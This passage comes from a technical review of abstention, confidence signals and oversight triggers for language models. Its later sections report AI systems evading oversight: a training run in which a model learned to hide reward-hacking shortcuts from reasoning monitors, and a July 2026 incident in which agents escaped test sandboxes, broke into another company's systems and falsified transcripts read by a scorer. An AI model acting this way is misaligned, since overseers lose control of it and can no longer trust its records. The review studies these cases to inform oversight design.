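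Repairing only the policy makes the model abstain whenever its stated confidence is low, as the external rule did in RiskEval. This can't recover any information lost when the model stated its confidence.

False alarms determine whether bypassing the self-report is worthwhile. Compared with doing nothing, the gate on the probe withholds 8 more right answers and prevents 32 wrong ones, so it raises the score if a wrong answer loses more than a quarter of a point. That calculation assumes 40% of the questions are unanswerable. If only 40 in 1,000 are, and the error rates stay the same, the gate withholds 128 more right answers to prevent the same 32 wrong ones. It then raises the score only if a wrong answer loses more than 4 points, and four out of five of the answers it withholds would have been right.

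The split between losses also depends on where the thresholds are set, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate constant. In this example the probe raises 9 false alarms, three times as many as the report. If the operator loosened the threshold on stated confidence until the report also raised 9, it might catch 20 unanswerable questions instead of 12. Eight of the 24 questions attributed to the report would then be due to the strict threshold instead.

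### Which reading survives

Self-report can be a bottleneck in the system, but only when the operator has a better signal to read. A gate that uses only a small model's stated confidence often misses information that token probabilities, repeated samples or a probe would provide. But for reasoning models, stated confidence is sometimes the best signal available, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment, an interim self-report delivered most of the probe's benefit in two of three models.

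A model's decision to answer or abstain does not literally have to pass through a self-report. Models answer wrongly even when nobody has asked for a report, they answer when their own report implies they should abstain, and their decisions reflect information that their reports lack.

The looser version is still possible, since the report and the decision may both draw on the shared internal state that Kumaran proposes. But that would not make self-report the bottleneck. If the shared state overestimates the accuracy of the model's answers, the report and the decision will both be wrong, and making the report more accurate would improve the decision only if doing so also changed the shared state.

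The failures in these studies therefore need different remedies. GPT-5-nano's losses in RiskEval came mainly from its policy, and a simple rule outside the model removed nearly all of them. When stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale but token probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones, the problem is the self-report, and the operator can use the token probabilities instead or let the model reason before it reports its confidence. The signal from the corruption probe in the arithmetic study could not identify the wrong answers, even with a better report or a stricter policy, so an operator would need a different source of evidence, such as a calculator that checks each step.

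## Training and steering models to act on internal signals

Developers can change how a model reports its confidence, the policy that turns confidence into an answer or an abstention, or the connection between an internal signal and the model's action. Each change also tests where the model loses the signal, but the test is rarely well controlled because fine-tuning usually changes the model's answers too.

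### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many questions and makes the attempts that earn high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then earns

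R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so whichever answer the model gives, its expected score is highest when it reports its actual probability of being correct. That score is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.49 if the model reports 70% confidence and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

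The reward needs both parts because, with the confidence penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty would bring this problem back even with both parts. An answer honestly given 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for an absurd answer given 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Before training, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

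| Measure | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and calibration |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC of stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other benchmarks: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other benchmarks: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other benchmarks: AUROC of stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.68 |

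The ranking carried over to new tasks almost intact, but the calibration did not, so an operator would need to refit the threshold for each task. The training does not make the model withhold answers, so the number of correct answers a gate blocks depends on the threshold the operator sets later.

On HotpotQA, the problem with the model trained only on correctness was mostly that its stated confidence didn't reflect the information in its token probabilities. The token probabilities ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence was no better than chance. On the other benchmarks, the token probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.60, so the new reward did more there than train the model to state a signal already present in its outputs.

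In a second experiment, on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other kinds of task fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, a larger drawback than in the first experiment.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward in a different notation. In its main test, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Reporting 35.8% confidence on every question would have scored 0.230, so the model learned to give higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be correct.

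Training changed the model's predicted probabilities mainly at the confidence number, but the geometry of the activations there stayed almost the same. One would expect this if training corrected the model's self-report without creating a new internal signal.

When low confidence triggered a document search, the trained model answered 41.6% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 28.4% for a baseline that always searched. The training must also have improved the answers themselves, because better triggering can't explain the whole gain. On Natural Questions, the trained model scored 52.4% while searching for only 25.0% of the questions. The baseline scored 29.2% without search and 25.4% when it always searched. If better triggering were the only cause, nearly every search would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one, which is unlikely given that always searching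 lowered the baseline's score.

### A failed distillation and its rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* used supervised fine-tuning instead. Before training, Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers, with an AUROC of 0.55. The researcher sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model then learned to give its most common answer with that target.

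Under the preregistered plan, training used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. But most of the remaining confidence targets were 95%, and the model learned to report 95% for nearly everything. The AUROC fell to 0.51, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's rule, the project should have stopped at that point.

In an unplanned second attempt, the researcher trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.77 on new trivia questions, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. The model now reported almost only two values:

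| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 384 | 114 |
| 5% | 494 | 110 | 384 |

A gate that released only the answers at 95% would withhold 110 of the 494 right answers. Accuracy also fell to 49.7%, so the total loss of right answers is larger. Compared with the untrained model answering everything, this system gives 188 fewer right answers and 314 fewer wrong ones per thousand questions. If a right answer earns one point, this is worthwhile when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.6 points.

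The targets measure how many samples were correct, not how many agreed, as the paper's title suggests, so computing them requires an answer key. They also make the task easier, because the model can learn to give low confidence to errors it repeats in every sample. Targets based on agreement would label those errors as confident.

The result still suggests that this model's report was losing information. A probe on the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.84, and training brought the report closer to that level. The improvement carried over only weakly to MMLU exam questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54% to 77%, but this gain is hard to interpret because the answer format and the software that read the answers also changed.

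### Announcing a reward for abstaining

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, try to change when a model abstains through the prompt alone. They ask the model for its confidence in each answer and tell it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 70%. They also add five principles to the prompt, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

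After every abstention, they made the model give its best guess, which shows what it had withheld. For comparison, they ranked answers by stated confidence and released the same share of them. These are the results on PopQA:

| Model | Share answered | Errors withheld, I-CALM | Right answers withheld, I-CALM | Errors withheld, confidence gate | Right answers withheld, confidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
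| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 63.6% | 19.2% | 66.0% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 50.1% | 12.1% | 47.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 68.5% | 19.5% | 63.6% | 36.1% |

Zong and colleagues measure the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, and report an average improvement of 28.7% over the best alternative. Most of that improvement comes from Llama, which improved by 78%. GPT-5 mini did slightly better with the external gate.

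The models respond to the announced points but don't use them to calculate when to answer. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moves the ideal confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%, but GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its errors at the lower penalty and 47% at the higher one. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered, yet it still gave 68% of its right answers. RiskEval also found that changing the penalty had little effect. Rewarding abstention has more effect, perhaps because the prompt then presents abstaining as desirable.

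Asking the model to state its confidence also affected its decision to answer or abstain. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with that request and 25% without it, and its abstentions distinguished errors from right answers less well without it. This somewhat supports the claim that a model's decision can depend on the confidence it reports, at least when the prompt asks for it.

Zong and colleagues repeated the test on 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the full prompt targeted errors better than its simpler versions in 14 of them. All the benchmarks used short factual questions with one right answer, so it is unclear whether the method would work for longer tasks.

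### Why training on the points scheme can backfire

Developers could build the points scheme into training instead of only announcing it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can produce a model that refuses everything.

In one analysis, if a model answers with probability a, each training step changes its tendency to answer in proportion to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.01 when a is 1%. If answering everything loses points on average, early training makes the model answer less. This can spread to questions it would get right, because all questions share part of the same mechanism. Once the model rarely answers, rewards for answering those questions have too little effect to bring the answers back.

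A common safeguard penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, but the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve seems to show progress.

Some training methods also erase the penalty for wrong answers by sampling a group of G responses to each question and rescaling the rewards within the group. If only one response is an answer and the rest are abstentions, that answer's rescaled reward is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the original penalty was. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but training pushes this threshold towards 50%.

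In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scheme took fewer than ten training steps to make the model stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. The proofs cover simplified models, and ordinary language models don't meet some of their assumptions.

Che and colleagues propose training the model to always answer and report its confidence, rewarding both as Damani and colleagues do, and applying the threshold only when the system is in use. Training can keep correcting the confidence reports because the model always gives them, whereas it can stop giving answers if it is allowed to abstain.

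Other researchers keep abstention as an action but adjust its reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent's basic reward for refusing is 1 minus its estimated chance of being right, with a correction when it refuses too often or too rarely. *REIN* (2026) penalises abstention on any question the model gets right in at least one of several samples. This is a generous definition of knowledge, since with eight samples, a question the model gets right only 10% of the time would have a 57% chance of counting as known.

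### Checking the question before answering it

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, address a different policy failure, in which a model answers a question that it could have identified as flawed. One of their questions states that quenching is the same as tempering and then asks how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy and ignored the false statement.

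Their benchmark, FaultyScience, contains over 15,000 flawed science questions. They tried each test question in three ways and counted how often the model identified the flaw:

| Model | Ordinary request | Request that mentions possible problems | Asked directly if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |

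The right-hand column probably overstates how well the models can recognize flawed questions. Every test question is flawed, so a model that always objected would score 100%, and the direct request makes objections more likely. Without a false-alarm rate, the size of the gap is uncertain.

To fix the problem, Ahn and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write both a diagnosis and an ordinary answer for each training question. They then fine-tuned the same model on both, starting each reply with a control token that marked its type. They counted the control token's loss separately so that a long reply couldn't outweigh it, and gave ordinary answers a weight of 0.6 relative to diagnoses. The trained model identified 67.8% of the flaws when given an ordinary request, up from 10.8%. Its accuracy on two ordinary reasoning benchmarks changed by about one point or less.

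However, the training data don't teach the model when to diagnose and when to answer, because every question appears once with a diagnosis and once with an answer. With no other information, a model trained with weights of 1 for diagnoses and 0.6 for answers would choose diagnosis 1/(1 + 0.6) = 62.5% of the time on every question, flawed or not.

A second version, trained on GPT-4's replies, shows signs of this. It chose the diagnosis mode on 54% of the flawed questions, but also on 32% of the sound questions in one benchmark and 20% in the other. It still answered most of those sound questions, but in the first benchmark it gave a diagnosis instead of an answer on 13% of them. The control token therefore doesn't fully control the reply. Ahn and colleagues didn't test either version on flawed questions from another source.

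### Teaching a model to say "I'm not sure"

Training can also connect an internal signal directly to the decision to abstain. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* describes a way to do this without an answer key. Researchers had six models answer 700 trivia questions and ranked the answers by their average log-probability. They then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions whose answers ranked lowest and to repeat its own answer, right or wrong, to the rest.

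For comparison, they used an answer key to train each model to abstain on the questions it had got wrong. They then matched the two methods to answer roughly the same share of 700 new questions:

| Model | Error rate, untrained | Error rate, trained with answer key | Error rate, trained on own confidence | Share answered after training on own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
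| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The error rates cover only the questions the model answered. For all six models, the difference between the two methods was within sampling error.

Achieving these rates means losing many right answers. When it answers every question, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B gets about 56 of every hundred right and 44 wrong. After training on its own confidence, it gives about 32 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so it loses 24 right answers to avoid 38 errors. The paper reports about seven useful abstentions for each wasted one, but these figures imply fewer than two for this model, so the ratio of seven probably comes from a more lenient threshold.

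Training on low-confidence questions without teaching the model to abstain did not reduce errors, so the improvement comes from abstention and not from learning facts. In the main error analysis, the model gave wrong answers to 36% of all questions with too much confidence for the signal to flag the errors. The method trains the model to repeat such answers.

The researchers didn't compare the trained model with the obvious alternative, an external gate that uses the same signal. The trained model has to imitate a ranking that the gate could use directly, but it doesn't need access to token probabilities once it is in use.

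*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with an external gate. On tasks with missing information, Qwen3-4B abstained correctly 79.4% of the time when the prompt told it to stop if something was missing. Adding a probe that ended the reasoning early, much as Liu and colleagues did, left this almost unchanged at 79.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.4%. The probe system also abstained on 33.3% of the answerable tasks, compared with 18.4% for the trained model. The test tasks came from the same source as the training tasks, so the trained model's advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

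### A marker for uncertainty during reasoning

A confidence score at the end of a reply comes too late to prevent a mistake halfway through the reasoning, so Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a special marker whenever it is unsure of a step. When the marker appears, software can pause the model and search for evidence.

The reward is 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the model has a chance p of being right, using the marker pays when

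3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p),

which means when p is below about 57%.

Across six factual benchmarks, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from the model finishing more of its replies, because the share that ended with a properly formatted answer rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

Guo and colleagues compared triggers for retrieval and found that their trained system flagged 88% of wrong answers, while an external probe on the untrained model flagged 86%. The published rates imply that the trained system also flagged about 25% of right answers and the probe about 28%, so the probe detected errors almost as well without any change to the model. However, the trained model made fewer errors to begin with (53% against 73%).

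The marker training changed the activations in the model's late layers considerably, unlike the confidence training. The model seems to have learned a new behaviour that goes beyond reporting a signal it already had. A similar method worked on a Qwen model. Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions, and they note that coding or longer tasks may need several kinds of marker.

### Steering towards abstention

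Developers can also steer a model without retraining it. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, 2026) looked for directions that control abstention on ambiguous questions, questions about invented things, and harmful requests. For each kind, they wrote 64 pairs of prompts that differ in one phrase, such as "the film *Casino Royale*" and "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*". They then calculated the direction as the difference between the average activations of the two versions.

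Adding any of the three directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random vectors had no effect. Directions from unrelated sets of prompts had weaker effects than those from matched pairs, probably because they also captured differences in wording.

But adding the directions also made the model abstain more often on questions it should have answered, and each direction affected the other kinds of abstention too. Steering a model to admit ignorance may therefore also make it refuse more requests on safety grounds.

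The best direction for detecting something in a model's activations may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose the average activations for two classes of question differ by 1 unit along each of two dimensions, but the variance within each class is 9 along the first dimension and 1 along the second. A good probe gives the first dimension only a ninth of the weight it gives the second, because the first is noisier, but moving the activations from one class's average to the other's requires an equal shift along both.

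Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

scaled to unit length. Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ describes the variation within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant. A large λ gives the plain difference, and a small one corrects strongly for noise. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

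For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the plain difference did. The choice mattered less for a direction meaning "unknown", where the probe direction produced about as much abstention as the plain difference in two of the three models.

They then steered the models towards "unknown" on 4,000 PopQA questions. They called an error confident if the model repeated it in at least four of five samples, and uncertain if it did so in at most two and no sample was right. The table gives the increase in abstention in percentage points:

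| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Right answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When Sadeghi and Becker steered more strongly, random directions also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. Almost any disturbance changes an answer the model barely prefers. The "unknown" direction produces more abstention than random directions do for the same disturbance, but it doesn't give access to knowledge of confident errors.

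The direction may not represent ignorance in general, either. Sadeghi and Becker derived it by contrasting questions the models never answered correctly in six attempts with questions they answered correctly at least once. The models already abstained on 68–92% of the first group without steering, so the direction mostly separates questions the model would abstain on from questions it would answer correctly.

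Steering every question can also bias a model towards refusal in general, a risk that *Dr. No* (2026) raises for models that process images. A gate can limit the steering to suspicious questions. When Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that a probe flagged, LLaMA abstained on 2% of its right answers instead of 7%, but kept only 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. Only Qwen met their preset target of keeping 80% of the gain while halving abstention on right answers. Once a gate has flagged a question, the software could withhold the answer, so steering is mainly useful when the operator wants the model to phrase its own reply.

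Probes transferred between models better than steering directions did. A probe for "unknown" taken from one model and applied to another achieved 89–96% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. A steering direction transferred in the same way produced only 30–79% as much abstention on uncertain errors as the second model's own direction.

### Agents that ask for help

Agents need a signal that works for actions as well as answers. In the collaborative placement task of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models asked more questions when their reported beliefs were more uncertain. But when they acted, the same uncertainty separated wrong placements from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.55–0.66. A rule that hedged whenever uncertainty was above the median would catch 57–68% of the wrong placements and interrupt 41–48% of the right ones.

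Methods based on activations may work better than token-level calibration. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that they consistently outperformed it on Bash, SQL and Python tasks, in tests of three models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes also use little enough compute to run at every step, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, provided the operator can read the activations.

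*LEASH* (October 2026) introduced a system that uses an internal uncertainty signal to decide when an agent operating a computer should hand over to a stronger model. The system doesn't require training the agent. The signal estimates the risk that the agent will fail, not how much the stronger model would help, and these differ when a task is too hard for both. *LEASH* tests the system on only one benchmark of computer tasks.

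The training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the benefit of asking directly. After the agent asks a question and gets a reply, a separate frozen model measures how much the reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is ln 3 (about 1.1). If the reply doesn't change the probability, the gain is zero, however uncertain the agent was. Computing the reward requires the correct answer, so it is available only in training. Afterwards the agent has to judge for itself which questions are worth asking. An agent that never asks during training never receives this reward, so the method can only improve agents that already ask sometimes.

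## What each trigger implies for human oversight

Choosing a trigger involves more than accuracy, because someone also has to set the threshold, check afterwards that the system applied it, and notice when the signal stops working. The table compares the triggers on these points. For the first four triggers, we assume that an external gate applies the threshold.

| | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Sampling agreement | Probe | Model's own decision |
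|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Developer, through training; the prompt can shift it |
| What an auditor can check in the logs | Reported number, threshold, any reasons given | Probabilities, threshold | Every sample, how the software grouped them, threshold | Score, threshold, version of the probe | The choice and any reasons given |
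| Access needed | Text | Token probabilities | Text, and the ability to ask again | Activations | Text |
| Running cost | A few tokens | None | Several full answers | Very little, after the cost of labelling examples | None |
| Typical failure | Scores bunch near the top | Says little after written reasoning | Misses errors that repeat in every sample | Detects wording or familiarity instead of error | Ignores the stakes |
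| Likely result if training rewards the model for getting past the trigger | High confidence in everything | Wrong answers get high probabilities too | Wrong answers repeat more consistently | Activations shift until the probe misses errors | The model answers everything |

The last row is mostly a prediction based on how training works. Che and colleagues showed a related collapse, in which a model trained on the points scheme learned to abstain on everything, but the other entries have less direct evidence.

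### Checks that share their errors

A second check is useful if it catches errors that the first one missed. One design lets the model decide whether to answer, then releases the answer only if the model also states high confidence. If stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, as Kumaran argues, the second check will tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

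Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly. Two checks are available, and each passes 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The system releases an answer only if both checks pass it. If each check passes a share m of some group of answers, the share that passes both is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' verdicts within that group. It is 0 if the verdicts are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

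| Checks | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 720 | 80 | 10.0% |
| Two checks, same verdicts (ρ = 1) | 720 | 80 | 10.0% |
| Two checks, partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 684 | 56 | 7.6% |
| Two checks, independent (ρ = 0) | 648 | 32 | 4.7% |

An overseer who assumes that the checks are independent will expect 32 wrong answers to get through, but 80 will if the checks share all their errors. If the checks are independent, the second one withholds 72 more right answers to prevent 48 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses more than 1.5 points.

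Stated confidence probably falls in the middle of this table. In Kumaran's four models without reasoning, whether the model would later stand by its answer explained 11–48% of the variation in its confidence labels, and whether the answer was right explained at most 5%, with each figure adjusted for the other factor. The pattern for token probabilities varied more between models. On SimpleQA, correctness explained 14% of the variation in Qwen 3's token probabilities and the later decision explained 2%, but for GPT-4o the figures were 13% and 27%. Token probabilities would therefore give a more independent check on Qwen 3's decisions than on GPT-4o's.

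Some agreement between checks is harmless, because two accurate checks will usually agree on whether an answer is right. The operator should therefore compare them only on wrong answers. In the example, the first check passes 80 of the 200 wrong answers. If the second passes 32 of those 80, that matches its usual rate of 40%, so its errors are independent of the first check's. If it passes 76, it catches only four of the wrong answers the first check missed and adds almost nothing. The test needs only a sample of questions with known answers.

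Checks that draw on different information are more likely to be independent. A calculator, a document search or a person doesn't share the model's state. A second model may share some of the first model's training data, but Tan and colleagues found that it repeated relatively few of that model's most consistent errors.

### Changing the threshold when the stakes change

With an external gate, an operator can raise the threshold from 75% to 90% when errors become more serious, and the change applies to the next question. If the system has logged the score of every answer for the past month, the operator can calculate which of those answers the new threshold would have withheld before making the change. An auditor can later see who changed the threshold, when, and what effect it had.

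The threshold also determines how much work reaches people. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71. At 0.85, the gate still has to withhold about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. If the gate sends every withheld answer to a person, those figures imply the following workload per 1,000 answers:

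| AUROC of the signal | Right answers sent to a person | Wrong answers sent to a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 390 | 231 | 621 |
| 0.85 | 210 | 222 | 432 |
| 0.95 | at most 38 | about 210 | at most 250 |

A team that can review 300 cases can't reach a 5% error rate with either of the weaker signals. It needs a better signal, more reviewers or a less ambitious target.

When the model itself decides whether to abstain or ask for help, nobody can look up the threshold or check how past decisions would have changed under a different one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that these hidden thresholds differ widely between models, and in RiskEval they hardly changed when the stakes rose. The threshold can also change when the developer releases a new version, as it seems to have between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in the Arctic study.

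Public benchmarks don't reveal the threshold either. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (2026) gave its hallucination rate as 15%, from tests by Artificial Analysis. On the revised version of that benchmark, the same model's rate is 4%. A hallucination rate depends on the questions and how well the model recognises its errors, as well as its willingness to answer. To know how a new version will behave, an operator has to test it on the questions it will receive.

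External gates also have limits. A gate can withhold an answer the model gives, but it can't release one the model declined to write. An operator who wants the system to attempt more questions therefore has to change the prompt or the model. Updating the model also changes the scores, so the operator has to refit the threshold and probably retrain any probe. The operator can just as easily lower the threshold for a bad reason, such as a backlog of cases to review, though the log will record the change.

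### Signals under training pressure

Training can make a signal less informative if it rewards the model for producing a particular value of the signal instead of an accurate one. Google described an analogous case in October 2026, involving reward hacking rather than confidence. Reward hacking is when a model in training earns the reward without doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

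Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses this run, which wasn't part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also quotes the report on a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the thoughts into account. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often in the first run.

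The reasoning became a misleading signal of how often the model took shortcuts. If the features of the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 but only 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a 10% improvement, even though the total had grown by a quarter. Someone who searched for suspicious words would have seen a much larger improvement.

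A confidence trigger could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer finds that users dislike hedged answers and rewards the model for sounding sure. The gate will withhold fewer answers and reviewers will have less to do, but the model will be wrong as often as before.

However, training on a signal doesn't have to damage it. Damani and colleagues made stated confidence more informative by rewarding accurate reports instead of high ones. Google's run, by contrast, penalized the model for mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it had taken one. A reward for accuracy requires questions with known answers, so it doesn't protect the signal on questions that nobody can grade.

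Google's policy is to avoid the pressure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google also avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, according to passages of the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz adds that the reasoning is getting harder to read anyway, and suggests that indirect pressure may be one cause.

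Indirect pressure on confidence is also hard to rule out. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the fewest escalations is selecting for high confidence, even if no reward depends on it. One precaution is to keep a signal that isn't used in training or in choosing between versions. If the model's stated confidence rises after an update while sampling agreement and accuracy stay the same, the operator has reason to suspect that the reports have become less informative.

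### What outside auditors can see

Outside auditors often see only a model's text. An auditor who can query the model can still ask for its confidence or take repeated samples, but one who receives only transcripts can do neither.

Investigators faced this problem after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

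The transcripts weren't fully reliable. The agents believed that a scorer would read them, and looked for ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, but it couldn't rule out more skillful attempts that it had missed.

Henry argues that the model seemed unreadable because nobody read its activations. That may be too hopeful about what activations would have revealed, since Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with long tasks in complex environments. Monitoring the model's text could also have helped. OpenAI says its usual monitor of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running.

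The incident suggests that, for abstention and help-seeking, the operator should record signals while the model runs, in a log the model can't edit. An auditor can recompute the activations later by feeding a transcript back through the model, but only if the operator has kept it. Otherwise, only the recorded scores remain. A probe score is a single number and takes almost no space to store, but an auditor can't interpret it without knowing how the operator trained and tested the probe.

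### Asking a model about its own computation

An auditor who sees only a model's text could still ask the model what happened inside it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether the answers would be useful. The eight models tested have 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and public weights, so Ferrara could alter their activations and know exactly what had changed.

In each trial, the model receives an ordinary benchmark question. Ferrara alters part of the model's computation, such as by scaling the activations at one layer, and then asks it whether anything has changed. In paired sham trials, Ferrara asks the same question without altering anything, so a model can't score well by always reporting a change. Other controls test whether the model is only reacting to general disruption, or whether someone reading the visible text could have guessed just as accurately.

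Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' reports detected interventions no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). But probes on the activations detected them with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% in the two models that Ferrara examined most closely. Ferrara also fine-tuned one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, on 400 examples of interventions and 400 shams, after which it correctly classified all 100 new interventions and all 100 new shams. The information was therefore in the model's activations before fine-tuning, but the model reported it only after a modest amount of training.

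The AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 is less informative than the number of trials suggests, because untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score. A constant answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 however many trials there are. The model's confidence in that answer did vary, and it separated interventions from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. Some of the signal reached the model's output, but not strongly enough to change its answer.

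Most of the other models were tested on only two questions from each benchmark, and the software may have scored one or two of them before they finished writing their reasoning. Ferrara also cites earlier experiments in which large production models sometimes detected an idea that researchers had inserted into their activations, with no false alarms in 100 trials. The result therefore applies to small models and to artificial changes, which differ from not knowing a fact. Ferrara's advice to check a model's account of itself against an internal measurement before relying on it is sound for any model.

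### Testimony or measurement

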